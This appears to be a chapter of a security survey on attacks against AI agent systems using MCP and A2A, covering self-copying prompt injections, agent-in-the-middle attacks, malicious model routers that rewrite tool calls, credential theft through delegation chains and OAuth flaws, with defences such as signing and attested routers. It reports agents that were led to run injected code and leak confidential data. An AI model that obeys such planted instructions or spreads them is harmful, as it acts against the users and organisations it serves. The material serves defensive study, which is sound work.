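An agent that accepts a planted instruction may pass it on. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested instructions that tell each agent to repeat them in its output to the next agent. The attacker only has to place the text in an email, PDF or web page that the first agent reads.

Lee and Tiwari tested a chain of agents in which the first read documents and later ones included a summarizer and a writer. They combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack: scams, malicious links and manipulated content. When all the agents shared one message history, self-copying instructions succeeded about 14% more often than ordinary ones with GPT-4o, and about three times as often with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the history, success fell by about 20%, but ordinary instructions rarely got past the second agent. Agents in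 an A2A chain are closer to this case, because each sees only what others send it.

Copying didn't always help. Stealing data required several agents to work together, and in longer chains where the agents shared one history, ordinary instructions did about 8% better than instructions the agents had to copy. Agents that had to copy the text as well as do the work had more chances to make mistakes.

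In a second experiment, agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs, and one was infected at the start. The instructions reached all 10 agents in 4.7 turns, and all 50 in about 11. The spread depended on the agents' memory system, in which a model scored each memory for importance. The infected text included a line telling the model to give that text the top score. Without that line, the infection died out after about three turns.

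Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it, which reduced successful attacks by only 5%. Combining the labels with special symbols that mark agent output blocked every attack. But the symbols alone had also blocked every attack until the researchers designed one to get around them, which succeeded 76% of the time. The combination would probably also let some attacks through if they were designed to get around it.

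*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows that an attack can pass between agents without copying itself. A user asks a group of agents to open a file or web page containing a fake error message, which makes it seem that the file must be run before it can be read. The agent that reads it reports the error as genuine, and a coordinating agent tells a third agent to run the attacker's code. The coordinator is more likely to believe the message because it comes from another agent in the group.

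The researchers tested this on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models. Malicious web pages succeeded in 45 to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Three older prompt injection templates succeeded in 0 to 1%. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, the file agent wrote some itself with a warning not to run it, and another agent ran it.

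The attacker controls only the content that an agent reads, just as in indirect prompt injection, although Triedman and colleagues present this as a different threat. The gap in success rates is large partly because they compared a new attack tailored to these systems with old stock phrases. The more important result is that individually cautious agents can be unsafe together. A malicious remote agent could send the same false error message itself, without waiting for anyone to open a web page.

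*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that communicate through chat services. The attacker could post in a shared channel like any other member and publish skills in a public marketplace. An infected agent wrote the attacker's instructions into its own configuration file, carried them out at each restart and passed them to agents it met. A trial counted as a success only if all three happened. Of 2,250 trials on five models, 63% succeeded.

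| Route | Success across five models | Average length of chain, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Skill from the marketplace | 82% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 |

Direct messages didn't travel as far because each agent reworded them slightly, gradually weakening the instructions. Success ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Allowing up to three attempts raised success against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

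Zhang and colleagues project that the worm could infect most of a network of 40,000 agents. They assume that in each cycle, every agent contacts five others and operators clean up 5% of infected agents. An infection then lasts 20 cycles on average, long enough for about 100 contacts, so the worm would die out only if fewer than about one attempt in a hundred worked. The best current models may be that resistant, since only 0.2% of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded in a different injection test. But the one-in-a-hundred threshold depends on the assumed contact rate, and a real network would include many weaker models.

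When the researchers switched on OpenClaw's own sandbox, it stopped the worm completely, but none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary controls enabled. For the furniture maker, a sandbox could keep a remote agent's instructions out of the assistant's configuration file, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from accepting a false credit report.

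## The compromised intermediary

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described the classical network attacker in 1983. This attacker can read, block, alter and replay any message on the network and send new ones, but can't decrypt messages or forge signatures without the right key.

TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that start with "https", removes most of those powers. It encrypts the traffic between two machines, detects changes and replays, and uses a certificate to confirm that the server controls the domain name the client requested. Someone running a café's Wi-Fi could still block a payment order from the clerk's laptop, or see its size and timing, but couldn't read or change the account number.

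TLS protects each connection separately. If the payment order goes through a gateway, the host's TLS connection ends there, and the gateway opens a second one to the payments firm. Both connections are secure, but the gateway holds the order in plain text between them and can change it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in services that forward requests to AI models. A2A chains have the same weakness, because each agent logs in only to the next one.

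Lotfi and colleagues chose not to use ProVerif, a program that checks protocols against a Dolev-Yao attacker, because their compliant adversary is an authorized participant. That reason isn't entirely convincing, since analysts can model a corrupt participant by giving its keys to the network attacker.

### Four intermediaries in the invoice example

The invoice example already has a gateway, a registry and a credit agent with subcontractors. Suppose the company also reaches its model through a router, a service that gives access to several AI developers' models through one address.

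| Intermediary | Position | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Links 5, 6 and 8 | Emails, payment orders, credit reports, tokens | All of these, in both directions |
| Model router | Link 2 | The whole context and the model's replies | What the model reads and the calls it proposes |
| Registry | Link 11 | Which servers and agents the company looks up | The names and addresses it lists |
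| Credit bureau's agent | Between links 8 and 9 | The company's questions and the subcontractors' findings | The questions it passes on and the report it returns |

A hostile gateway can steal the deposit in a way the clerk cannot detect. The clerk sees the timber merchant's account number and approves the payment. The gateway then substitutes the thief's number and forwards the call with the host's genuine token. When the payments firm confirms the transfer, the gateway puts the merchant's number back into the reply. The host and the payments firm hold different records of the same payment, and probably nobody will compare them until the merchant complains. CaMeL wouldn't prevent this, because its interpreter checks the call on the host, before the gateway changes it.

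A model router changes the call before the host shows it to the clerk, so a careful clerk might spot the wrong account number. But the router can read more than the gateway, because the context it receives combines the clerk's requests with the output of every tool. It normally can't read the tokens for the tool servers, which the host attaches to its requests to those servers, but it can read any password in an email included in the context. It could also defeat CaMeL by rewriting the planner's program on its way back to the host.

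The registry could direct the company to a fraudster's server, but it doesn't carry any of the traffic after that. The company can protect itself by checking the address against the one on the payments firm's website.

The credit bureau's agent is harder to check because changing messages is part of its job. It turns the company's request into questions for its subcontractors, then turns their findings into a report. The company can't easily tell a dishonest summary from a careless one.

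### Agent-in-the-middle attacks

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who intercepts the messages sent to one agent in a group. The attacker knows the group's task, but not how the agents are connected or which models they use. The attacker can't alter the agents, their tools or the messages between other agents.

The attack uses a separate language model to write instructions for the victim. In round t, it produces

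I_t = A(I_{t−1}, M_t, G),

where A is the attacking model, I_{t−1} is its previous instruction, M_t is the set of newly intercepted messages and G is the attacker's goal. The model judges how well its last instruction worked and writes a new one to suit the victim's role. This makes the attacker adaptive, like those of Nasr and colleagues.

The researchers built groups of agents with two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and gave them multiple-choice science questions and programming tasks. All the agents, including the attacker's, ran on GPT-4o. In some tests, the attacker wanted the group to refuse to help. In others, the goal was a specific bad output, either an answer letter shifted four places or code with an extra function that scans the user's file names. With AutoGen, success rates depended on how the agents were connected.

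| Connections between agents | Wrong answer letter | Extra function in code | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 88–93% | 95–97% | 86–96% |
| Tree | 41–45% | 90–91% | 74–94% |
| Every agent talks to every other | 44–51% | 92–96% | 87–95% |
| Random | 41–52% | 77–83% | 66–89% |

Chains were the most vulnerable overall, probably because later agents have no other source to check against. An A2A delegation chain has the same structure. The speaking order also mattered. In fully connected groups answering biology questions, the attack produced the wrong letter 44% of the time when the victim spoke second and 95% when it spoke third and last.

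He and colleagues also attacked two multi-agent software development systems. Against MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded in 76 to 100% of cases. Against ChatDev, it succeeded in 45 to 69% of cases through the agents playing the technology officer and the programmer, but never through those playing the chief executive and the product officer. The paper's claim of over 40% success "in all cases" is therefore wrong for ChatDev. ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for each phase, which may explain why the early agents resisted. If so, restricting agents to narrow message formats could be a useful defence.

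The study by He and colleagues assumes that the attacker gets access by eavesdropping on the network, which properly configured TLS would prevent. A gateway or another agent in the chain is a more realistic attacker. The study's attacker has to persuade the victim's model, and newer models may be harder to persuade than GPT-4o. A gateway could more easily change an account number, which doesn't require persuading any model.

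### Malicious model routers

Developers use routers because these services are cheap, handle several models with one key, or work in countries where AI companies don't sell directly. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of 428 routers, 28 paid and 400 free. As Crosley (2026) explains in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for harmful effects. They also exposed bait to the routers, such as working cloud credentials that nobody else had a reason to use.

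| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put an attacker's command or package into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of the bait cloud credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a bait cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers attacked only after the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was running without human approval on a Rust or Go project. A short trial would have missed both, so the true number of malicious routers may be higher than nine. On the other hand, most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it left out routers sold to large companies. The 2% rate is therefore a poor estimate for the router that a furniture maker would buy.

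*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed code injections in 3,332 responses from 20 routers. The responses came from two rounds of coding and setup requests. Each router offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, accepted cards or PayPal and had an English interface.

This is consistent with the earlier result. If 9 in 428 routers inject code, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 20 is (1 − 9/428)^20, or about 65%. Wu and colleagues also sent separate, harmless requests with no secrets in them and didn't execute any tool calls, so their test would not have triggered a router that injects code only during long autonomous sessions.

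They did find other problems. Four routers returned a total of 30 calls to a tool after the request had disabled tool use, though 24 came from one router and none recurred in the second round. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. These routers may have added hidden instructions to the prompt or just overstated the count, and the customer can't tell which.

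A router can also replace the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that sold access to GPT-5 at the full official price but whose answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. A company that chose a model because its system card reported a low success rate for prompt injections could unknowingly be using one with a far higher rate.

Users may not know which routers handle their traffic, because one router can buy access from another and only the first is visible to the client. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with deliberately insecure decoy routers, which other routers began to use as suppliers. The decoys carried 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so it would have run a command that a router had changed.

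### What coding agents do with altered calls

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after a router alters a response. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each one into recorded sessions of three real programming tasks, with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode as the agents. The simplest attack replaced the model's whole response with the malicious call. Others added the call to the genuine response, rewrote the explanation to match it, or regenerated the response so that no edit was visible.

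None of the four agents blocked any malicious calls, even in modes stricter than those that approve everything automatically. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, uses an instruction in the prompt to restrict the model to reading, but that instruction has no effect on a call that the router adds afterwards. Automatic reviews also failed, because the review requests went through the same router. Fu and colleagues didn't test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so their results don't show how many of these calls a user would have caught.

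Two further defences, tested with Claude Code, each blocked some of the malicious calls. A list of approved domains and software packages blocked 31 to 44%. A second model, reached through a direct connection to its provider, reviewed each call and blocked 39 to 64%. Users might not notice the remaining calls from the agent's results, since one malicious call lowered agents' task completion rate by at most about 7 percentage points.

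Liu and colleagues had better results with a similar list, which blocked every injection in a synthetic test with a 1% false alarm rate. But as Crosley reports, an attacker who knew about the list got past it every time, for example by hosting the malicious code on an approved domain.

### Attacks on honest gateways

A company can run its own router or gateway to avoid trusting an outside operator, but an intruder who takes it over can see the same traffic that operator would have seen. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, that stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Crosley describes a separate flaw in LiteLLM, fixed in August, that let any logged-in user redirect a request so that the gateway sent its provider keys to an outside address.

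*InferD* (2026) provides evidence that attackers look for such gateways. The study used a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks, to imitate LiteLLM. Attackers sent it requests that tried to start a credential-stealing program through MCP's setting for launching local servers. The gateway's ordinary reply would have carried any credentials the program found, so a company watching for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed the theft. The honeypot didn't run the program, so this is evidence only of attempts.

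### How a user's identity disappears

An intermediary can also collect credentials because the next party in a chain doesn't know who made the original request. Lotfi and colleagues describe an attack with a user and three agents, the second of which is hostile. In the invoice example, the hostile agent could be the credit bureau's, and the target could be an online accounting service that holds the furniture maker's payment records.

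1. The clerk logs in to the assistant and asks for a credit check on the timber merchant. At this point, the host knows who the clerk is.
2. The host sends the task to the bureau's agent and authenticates with its own credentials. A2A messages have no standard field for the original user, so the clerk's identity disappears here.
3. The bureau's agent delegates part of the task to a subcontractor. The subcontractor knows that the bureau is asking, but not that the furniture maker or the clerk started the chain.
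4. The subcontractor wants to compare the merchant with other suppliers in the payment records. It pauses the task and asks for a login to the accounting service.
5. The request travels back through the bureau's agent to the host. It doesn't identify the agent that asked or how many agents are in the chain.
6. The host shows the clerk a sign-in request that seems to come from the company's own assistant. The accounting service knows nothing about the chain either. The clerk signs in, and the service issues a credential.
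7. The host sends the credential down the chain. The bureau's agent passes it to the subcontractor but keeps a copy, which it can use to read the payment records after the credit check is over.

The bureau's agent could probably skip the subcontractor and invent the request in step 4, since the host would receive nearly the same message. It could also repeat the attack with every client that asks for a credit check.

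The theft depends on the credential passing through the chain. In A2A, users are supposed to obtain credentials outside the protocol, and agents must protect them. But the sign-in request doesn't identify the agent that needs the credential, so the host can't send it directly to that agent.

Lotfi and colleagues propose requiring every sign-in request to carry a signed record of who started the task and which agents have delegated it since. The clerk could then see that an unknown subcontractor is requesting access to the payment records, and refuse.

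### Signing messages from end to end

In end-to-end signing, a message's creator signs it and the final recipient checks the signature, so an intermediary can't change the message undetected. Liu and colleagues want model providers to sign each tool call. According to Crosley, the signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason the response ended, and a random number from the client that prevents reuse of an old response. None of the major providers offered this when they wrote.

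Such a signature would have exposed the nine routers that rewrote tool calls, but the proposed fields don't include the request. A router could still add an instruction to the request, and the provider would sign the harmful call that the model wrote in response. The provider should therefore also sign a hash of the request it received, which the client could compare with a hash of the request it sent.

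A signature doesn't hide a message's contents either. The 17 routers linked to misuse of the bait credentials only needed to read the traffic. Hiding the contents from an intermediary requires encrypting them for the final recipient, but a router has to read some of the request to route it.

A signature would help the furniture maker most on the payment call. If the host signed the call and the payments firm checked the signature, the gateway could no longer swap the account number. The company would lose some of the gateway's functions, however, because any useful change to the call, such as translating it into another format, would also break the signature.

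Signing works less well for the credit bureau's agent because it is supposed to write something new. The subcontractor could sign its findings, and the bureau could attach them to the report for comparison. But this would reveal which subcontractor the bureau uses, and A2A lets agents keep that private.

### Token exchange and sender-bound tokens

In OAuth token exchange, an agent trades its token for a new one meant for the next step. The new token can name both the original user and the agent acting for them, and it can be limited to one service. This is safer than token passthrough, in which a program forwards the same token unchanged. In the accounting example, the new token would identify a subcontractor as requesting the records on the clerk's behalf.

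A sender-bound token works only with a private key. The sender proves it holds the key by signing each request (a method called DPoP) or through mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. If the accounting service bound its credential to the subcontractor's key, the copy kept by the bureau's agent would be useless.

This protection depends on binding the credential to the right key. If the clerk knowingly lets the bureau's agent read the payment records, the agent will have a valid token and the matching key. It can then copy the records and sell them, and the accounting service will receive only authorized requests.

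### Attested routers

Xie and colleagues try to remove the router operator's access to messages. Their system, AEGIS, ends the TLS connection inside an enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's operator can't read or modify. Before sending anything, the client checks an attestation, a hardware-signed statement that identifies the exact code in the enclave. The operator still handles accounts and billing, but sees only metadata such as message sizes, timing and token counts.

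AEGIS blocked all the router attacks that Xie and colleagues tried, and added about six milliseconds to each request. It comes closer than signatures or tokens to removing the need to trust the router. An attestation shows which code is running but not whether that code is safe, so someone has to read it. This is realistic because the trusted part is only 851 lines long. When the researchers planted ten violations of its security rules, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The design also assumes that the hardware is sound and the model provider is honest.

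Most of this would suit an MCP gateway that only forwards messages, but would be of little use for a credit agent, whose behaviour depends on a language model and on judgements that nobody can verify by reading 851 lines of code.

### InterSAGE

*InterSAGE*, published in August 2026, would add four layers of security to protocols such as MCP and A2A.

- An identity card links an agent to its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs. A TLS certificate links a key only to a domain name.
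- Signed credentials replace the unverified skills on an agent card. A skill's distributor or a tool's provider issues each credential for one particular agent, so another agent can't reuse it.
- Permissions can only shrink as they pass from the developer to the operator and on to the running agent. If S is the set of permitted actions, then S(agent) ⊆ S(operator) ⊆ S(developer), and a mistake in a later policy can't add to it.
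- A log records each action with the agent's signature, and each entry depends on the one before, so that later changes to the log are detectable.

The limits on permissions are probably the most useful part for addressing the identity loss in A2A, because they could stop the bureau's agent from using powers that the furniture maker never gave it. An expired internet draft, *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, proposes something similar, with a signed policy at the start of the chain and a receipt from each agent in it.

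InterSAGE presents a design and leaves proofs and performance tests to later papers. The design's log relies on a trusted system kernel to protect the signing key. This is a weak point if the agent's operator is the attacker, since operators usually control the machines their agents run on.

Even if all of it worked, the credit bureau's agent would be allowed to write credit reports and could write a false one. InterSAGE would record that report with a valid signature.

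## Attacks on credentials and authorization

An attacker with a stolen access token looks like a legitimate user to the service that receives it, so they don't need to run a tool server, join a delegation chain or get any text in front of the model. Noam Atias, a security researcher at Akamai, points out that most discussion of MCP security is about attackers tricking agents into misusing their tools, but attackers can also target MCP servers directly with ordinary web application attacks.

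The Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) own security guide is mostly about attackers of this ordinary kind. It covers the attacks below and compromised local servers, but does not mention prompt injection.

| Attack | Attacker | Victim | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Outsider with a malicious client | User of a proxy server | An old consent covers a new client |
| Token passthrough | Holder of a token meant for another service | The service behind a tool server | The tool server forwards a token it should reject |
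| Request forgery | Malicious tool server | Whoever runs the client | The client fetches an internal address |
| Request forgery against a login service | Malicious client | The login service | The login service fetches an internal address |
| Handle hijacking | Anyone who gets or guesses a handle | The user who owns it | The server doesn't check ownership |
| Mix-up | Operator of a hostile login service | User of an honest login service | The client sends a login code to the wrong service |
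| Client impersonation | Program on the user's machine | The user | The user approves a familiar name, but another program gets the code |
| Unsafe login address | Malicious tool server | The client's user | The client runs code hidden in the address |
| Broad token | Anyone who steals it | The user | One theft opens many tools |

None of these attacks has to deceive a model. Two of them need a person to click a link or approve a login. The guide's narrow focus is partly deliberate, because the guide supplements MCP's authorization rules and is written for the people who implement them. But a company that used it as a complete threat model would overlook the threat from the stranger who emails the accounts mailbox.

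### The steps of an OAuth login

Several of these attacks exploit the way a program gets its token. In a typical OAuth login, the program never sees the user's password.

1. The program registers with the login service and gets a client ID. It also registers a redirect address, to which the login service will later send the user's browser.
2. The program opens the login service's page in the browser, with its client ID and redirect address in the request.
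3. The user signs in and agrees to the permissions. The login service sends the browser to the redirect address with an authorization code.
4. The program exchanges the code for an access token.

MCP clients must also use PKCE, in which the client creates a secret at the start and has to present it in step 4, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.

### The confused deputy on a proxy server

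In MCP, a proxy server is a tool server that passes requests to another company's service. The furniture maker's email server is a proxy server if a separate mail provider runs the mailbox. The assistant logs in to the email server, which logs in to the mail provider using the same client ID for every assistant. An outsider can exploit this shared ID if the email server also offers dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself automatically.

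1. The clerk connects the assistant to the email server and agrees, on the mail provider's page, that the email server may read the mailbox. The provider saves a cookie in the clerk's browser that records consent for the email server's client ID.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the email server and gives the attacker's own website as its redirect address.
3. The attacker sends the clerk a link that starts a login for the new client.
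4. The clerk clicks on it. The email server forwards the browser to the mail provider under its usual client ID.
5. The provider finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The email server treats the login as approved and sends an authorization code to the attacker's website.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can read the mailbox as the clerk.

The confused deputy in this attack is the email server, which uses the clerk's consent to act for the attacker. The attack would work even if the assistant were switched off. PKCE doesn't prevent it, because the attacker started the login and so holds the secret that PKCE checks. The model is the deputy in a different attack, where text from one tool server causes a payment through another.

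The attack needs a shared client ID, dynamic registration, a consent cookie and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent itself. The Model Context Protocol requires proxies to ask, so the email server must remember which clients each user has approved and show its own consent page for any new one. The page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the authorization code. The address is the best clue to an attack, since the attacker can choose a reassuring name.

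The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration, but according to the current Model Context Protocol guide, the attack still applies to proxies that support it. The preferred replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document, a file that describes the client and whose web address serves as the client's ID. This probably wouldn't stop the attack on its own, because an attacker can publish such a file too, but it does give the login service a domain name to check.

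### Tokens meant for another service

In the invoice example, a hostile email server can't pay anyone directly unless the payments server accepts a token the email server has received. Both servers accept tokens from the same login service. If those tokens don't identify the server they are for and their permissions are broad enough, the email server's operator could present the token from a search request to the payments server.

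MCP gives each token an audience, meaning the one server that should accept it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the intended server when it requests a token, and requires the server to reject any token issued for a different server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* adds that audience binding works only when the login service supports it.

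A server that skips the audience check may also forward the client's token to another service, a practice called token passthrough. Suppose the payments server passed every token to the bank without checking it. A thief with a token stolen from the company's expenses app could send it through the payments server, and the bank might assume the payments firm had checked it. Any limits the payments firm was supposed to enforce would fail, and the bank's logs could list the wrong program as the source of the request. MCP forbids passthrough and requires the payments server to call the bank with a separate token issued by the bank's login service.

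### Requests forced towards internal addresses

A client has to find the login service before it can log in. It sends a request without a token, and the tool server replies with the address of a file. That file names the login service, which publishes a second file that lists more addresses. The client fetches these one after another, and a hostile tool server can influence all of them.

If the client runs on a machine inside the company's network, the hostile server can direct it to addresses that outsiders can't reach, such as a database, an administration page, or the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery. The reply goes to the client, but parts of it may leak to the attacker through error messages or later login steps.

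The vulnerability feed CraftedSignal lists a case of this kind as CVE-2026-45609. When dynamic registration was switched on, the mcp-security framework fetched login addresses from untrusted sources without checking them.

The newer registration method exposes login services to a similar attack, because they fetch a metadata file from an address supplied by an unknown client.

The natural defence is to refuse internal addresses, but developers easily get this wrong. A domain name can point to a public address when the client checks it and to an internal one when the client connects, a trick called DNS rebinding. An acceptable address can also redirect the client to a forbidden one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) describes an MCP server whose developers responded to a request forgery report by filtering out IP addresses, but attackers could bypass the filter. Model Context Protocol advises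 against writing such filters by hand and suggests sending the client's requests through an outgoing proxy that blocks internal destinations.

### The flaw at Google, JPMorgan and three other organizations

Attackers can also make tool servers send requests for them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organizations had fixed this type of flaw by October: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, France's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found all five flaws. In each case, the server took all or part of an address from an agent and sent a request there without checking where it led. Anyone who can influence the agent's call can use this flaw to attack the organization that runs the server.

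Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases sanitized the input it received but didn't restrict redirects or check the final address. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10, and the official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), has no separate government score. The rating also indicates that Google knew of no reported exploitation when the record appeared in July.

A JPMorgan server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an approved list, and the other fetched any address the caller supplied. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

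In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would all make the same mistake. The JPMorgan case fits this prediction well, because the bank had adapted an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address, so the flaw wasn't inherited from that project. But five cases found by someone searching for one kind of bug don't show how common it is. The details of the JPMorgan and Weaviate cases also come from Mohiuddin, whereas Google published its own advisory.

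MCP's guide mostly covers requests forged through clients and login services. A developer could follow it closely and still release a tool server with this flaw.

According to NVD, either an attacker or "a malicious data-driven prompt" can trigger the Google flaw. An attacker with access to the server can send the harmful argument directly. One without access can plant text in a document and hope that a model passes the argument on. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an internet draft from June, explains why developers overlook the second route. They assume that an authorized host has supplied and vetted the arguments, but a model wrote them after reading untrusted text. The draft therefore requires servers to distrust every argument and to check an address when they connect to it. Its claim that MCP has no binding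 security requirements goes too far, since the authorization chapter contains dozens.

### Hijacked state handles

Attackers can also target the handles that replaced MCP's session IDs. Suppose the payments server lets a host prepare a batch of payments and uses batch numbers, issued in order, as handles. The furniture maker's batch is 1042. Another customer of the payments firm, whose batch is 1041, logs in with valid credentials and asks to edit 1042. If the server checks only that the batch exists, this customer can replace the timber merchant's account number.

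The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies that servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. Servers should also make handles random and store each one under the user ID from the verified token, so that nobody else can use a handle they guess correctly. Using another user's handle closely resembles the attack on A2A conversations that Lotfi and colleagues found, except that MCP has a written rule against it.

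Some developers of MCP servers evidently leave out ownership checks. In *Your MCP Server Is an Attacker’s Dream*, Mahajan counts more than 15 servers with critical authorization bugs and lists the lack of these checks first among the causes.

Prompt injection could help an attacker get the handle, because the handle appears in the model's context. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that text in a support ticket could make the model reveal a handle or use one that the attacker planted. The title is true only of servers that break the rule by not tying handles to users. If the payments server ties batch 1042 to the furniture maker, a thief who learns the number can't use it, and the clerk's assistant can't open a batch that belongs to the thief. Tying handles to users doesn't help if planted text makes the assistant change the furniture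 maker's own batch, because the request then carries the right user's token and handle.

### Authorization rules from 2024 to July 2026

MCP launched without any authorization rules and has changed them in every revision since (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*).

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None specified; developers choose their own method |
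| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server that a token is for |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents become a recommended way to register |
| July 2026 | Dynamic registration deprecated; clients must check which login service replied |

The July check addresses the mix-up attack. A client may deal with many login services, and a hostile one can try to make it hand over a code that an honest service issued. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends its secret to the hostile service along with the code. The client must now record which service it expects and compare that with the issuer named in the reply. This is already mandatory for clients whenever the reply names an issuer, although Dhamsania advises companies to do it before it becomes mandatory. Login services don't yet have to name the issuer, but a future revision of Model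 Context Protocol is expected to require it. Until then, the check doesn't protect users of an honest service that omits the name.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also describes a stricter rule for the credentials that identify a client to a login service. Clients must store these credentials by issuer, must not use them with any other login service, and must register again if a tool server switches login services.

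All of this applies only to servers that use authorization, which is still optional in MCP. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) is therefore misleading when it reports that the July revision mandates OAuth 2.1. In May, the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), found that many implementations had no authentication. Kale cites an April scan by Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet. Some of them presumably require a login, so the number open to anyone was probably lower.

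The rules also allow overly broad tokens. NSA gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, where users granted access to all their repositories, public and private, instead of particular ones. MCP recommends starting with few permissions and requesting more when a task needs them. But if a server doesn't specify which permissions a request requires, the client falls back on requesting every permission the server lists. The guide calls publishing a complete list a common mistake, and when a server does this, the fallback produces a token with every permission the server offers.

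### What the stateless design leaves to developers

In June, a month before the final revision, Akamai published a critical report by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, *The New MCP Specification*. It credits the revision with ending protocol session theft and tightening logins, but argues that the design also moves security decisions from the protocol to each server's developers. It also describes several new attacks.

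| Feature | Attack | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| State that the client holds and returns | A client alters it to enter another user's workflow | Servers should verify it, but MCP sets no standard method |
| Metadata attached to requests | A client adds a false claim to be an administrator | The server can take the user's identity from the token instead |
| Headers that repeat part of the request | A client puts one operation in the header and another in the body | Servers must reject a mismatch |
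| Interactive panels inside the AI application | An attacker stores a script that shows other users a fake form | The panel runs in a sandbox |
| Long-running tasks | A client starts expensive jobs and disconnects | Quotas, if the developer sets them |

In most of these rows, a malicious client attacks the server or the server's other customers, the reverse of an attack by a hostile tool server. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* is the source for the rule on mismatched headers, and that rule removes much of the risk they pose. A gateway that reads only the header could still let a harmful request through, so Tigera recommends that gateways keep reading the body for sensitive operations.

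MCP's maintainers don't seem to have replied to Akamai directly. Their post on the draft revision, *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate*, summarizes the approach as "Stateless protocol, stateful applications", with servers issuing explicit handles as ordinary web services always have. The comparison is fair, but over decades of using such handles, web developers have repeatedly forgotten to check that a handle belongs to whoever presents it.

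Akamai overstates how much protection the old design gave. According to NSA, the earlier protocol already let developers decide whether to tie a session to a user's identity. A careless developer could therefore make the same mistake with a session ID as with a handle. The change matters more for companies whose security products inspected a connection only when it opened, because those products now have to check every request. The Agentic AI Foundation concedes in a post that teams who treat governance as an afterthought will end up with a system that scales well and "audits poorly".

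### Valid tokens and injected instructions

In July 2026, Manifold Security published an attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. *Invisible Ink* (2026) explains how the attacker hid instructions in the description of a proposed code change. The text was invisible in a browser, but a reviewer's AI coding assistant read it.

1. It accessed a pipeline (an automated build process) in another project, which the attacker had no permission to enter.
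2. It retrieved confidential pages from that project's wiki.
3. It posted them under the attacker's proposed change, where the attacker could read them.

The assistant used the reviewer's permissions throughout, so the activity looked authorized even though the attacker never had the reviewer's credentials. Microsoft had already added spotlighting, but its MCP server didn't mark untrusted text consistently. Marking it everywhere would be a sensible fix, though adaptive attacks usually get past spotlighting.

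If an email persuades the furniture maker's assistant to pay a thief, better token checks will not stop the payment. The payments server receives an unexpired token that the right login service issued for that server. If the token is sender-bound, the host holds the matching key. The clerk is entitled to make payments, and the token permits them. The checks all pass because they establish which program is calling and on whose behalf. They cannot detect that the account number came from a stranger's email.

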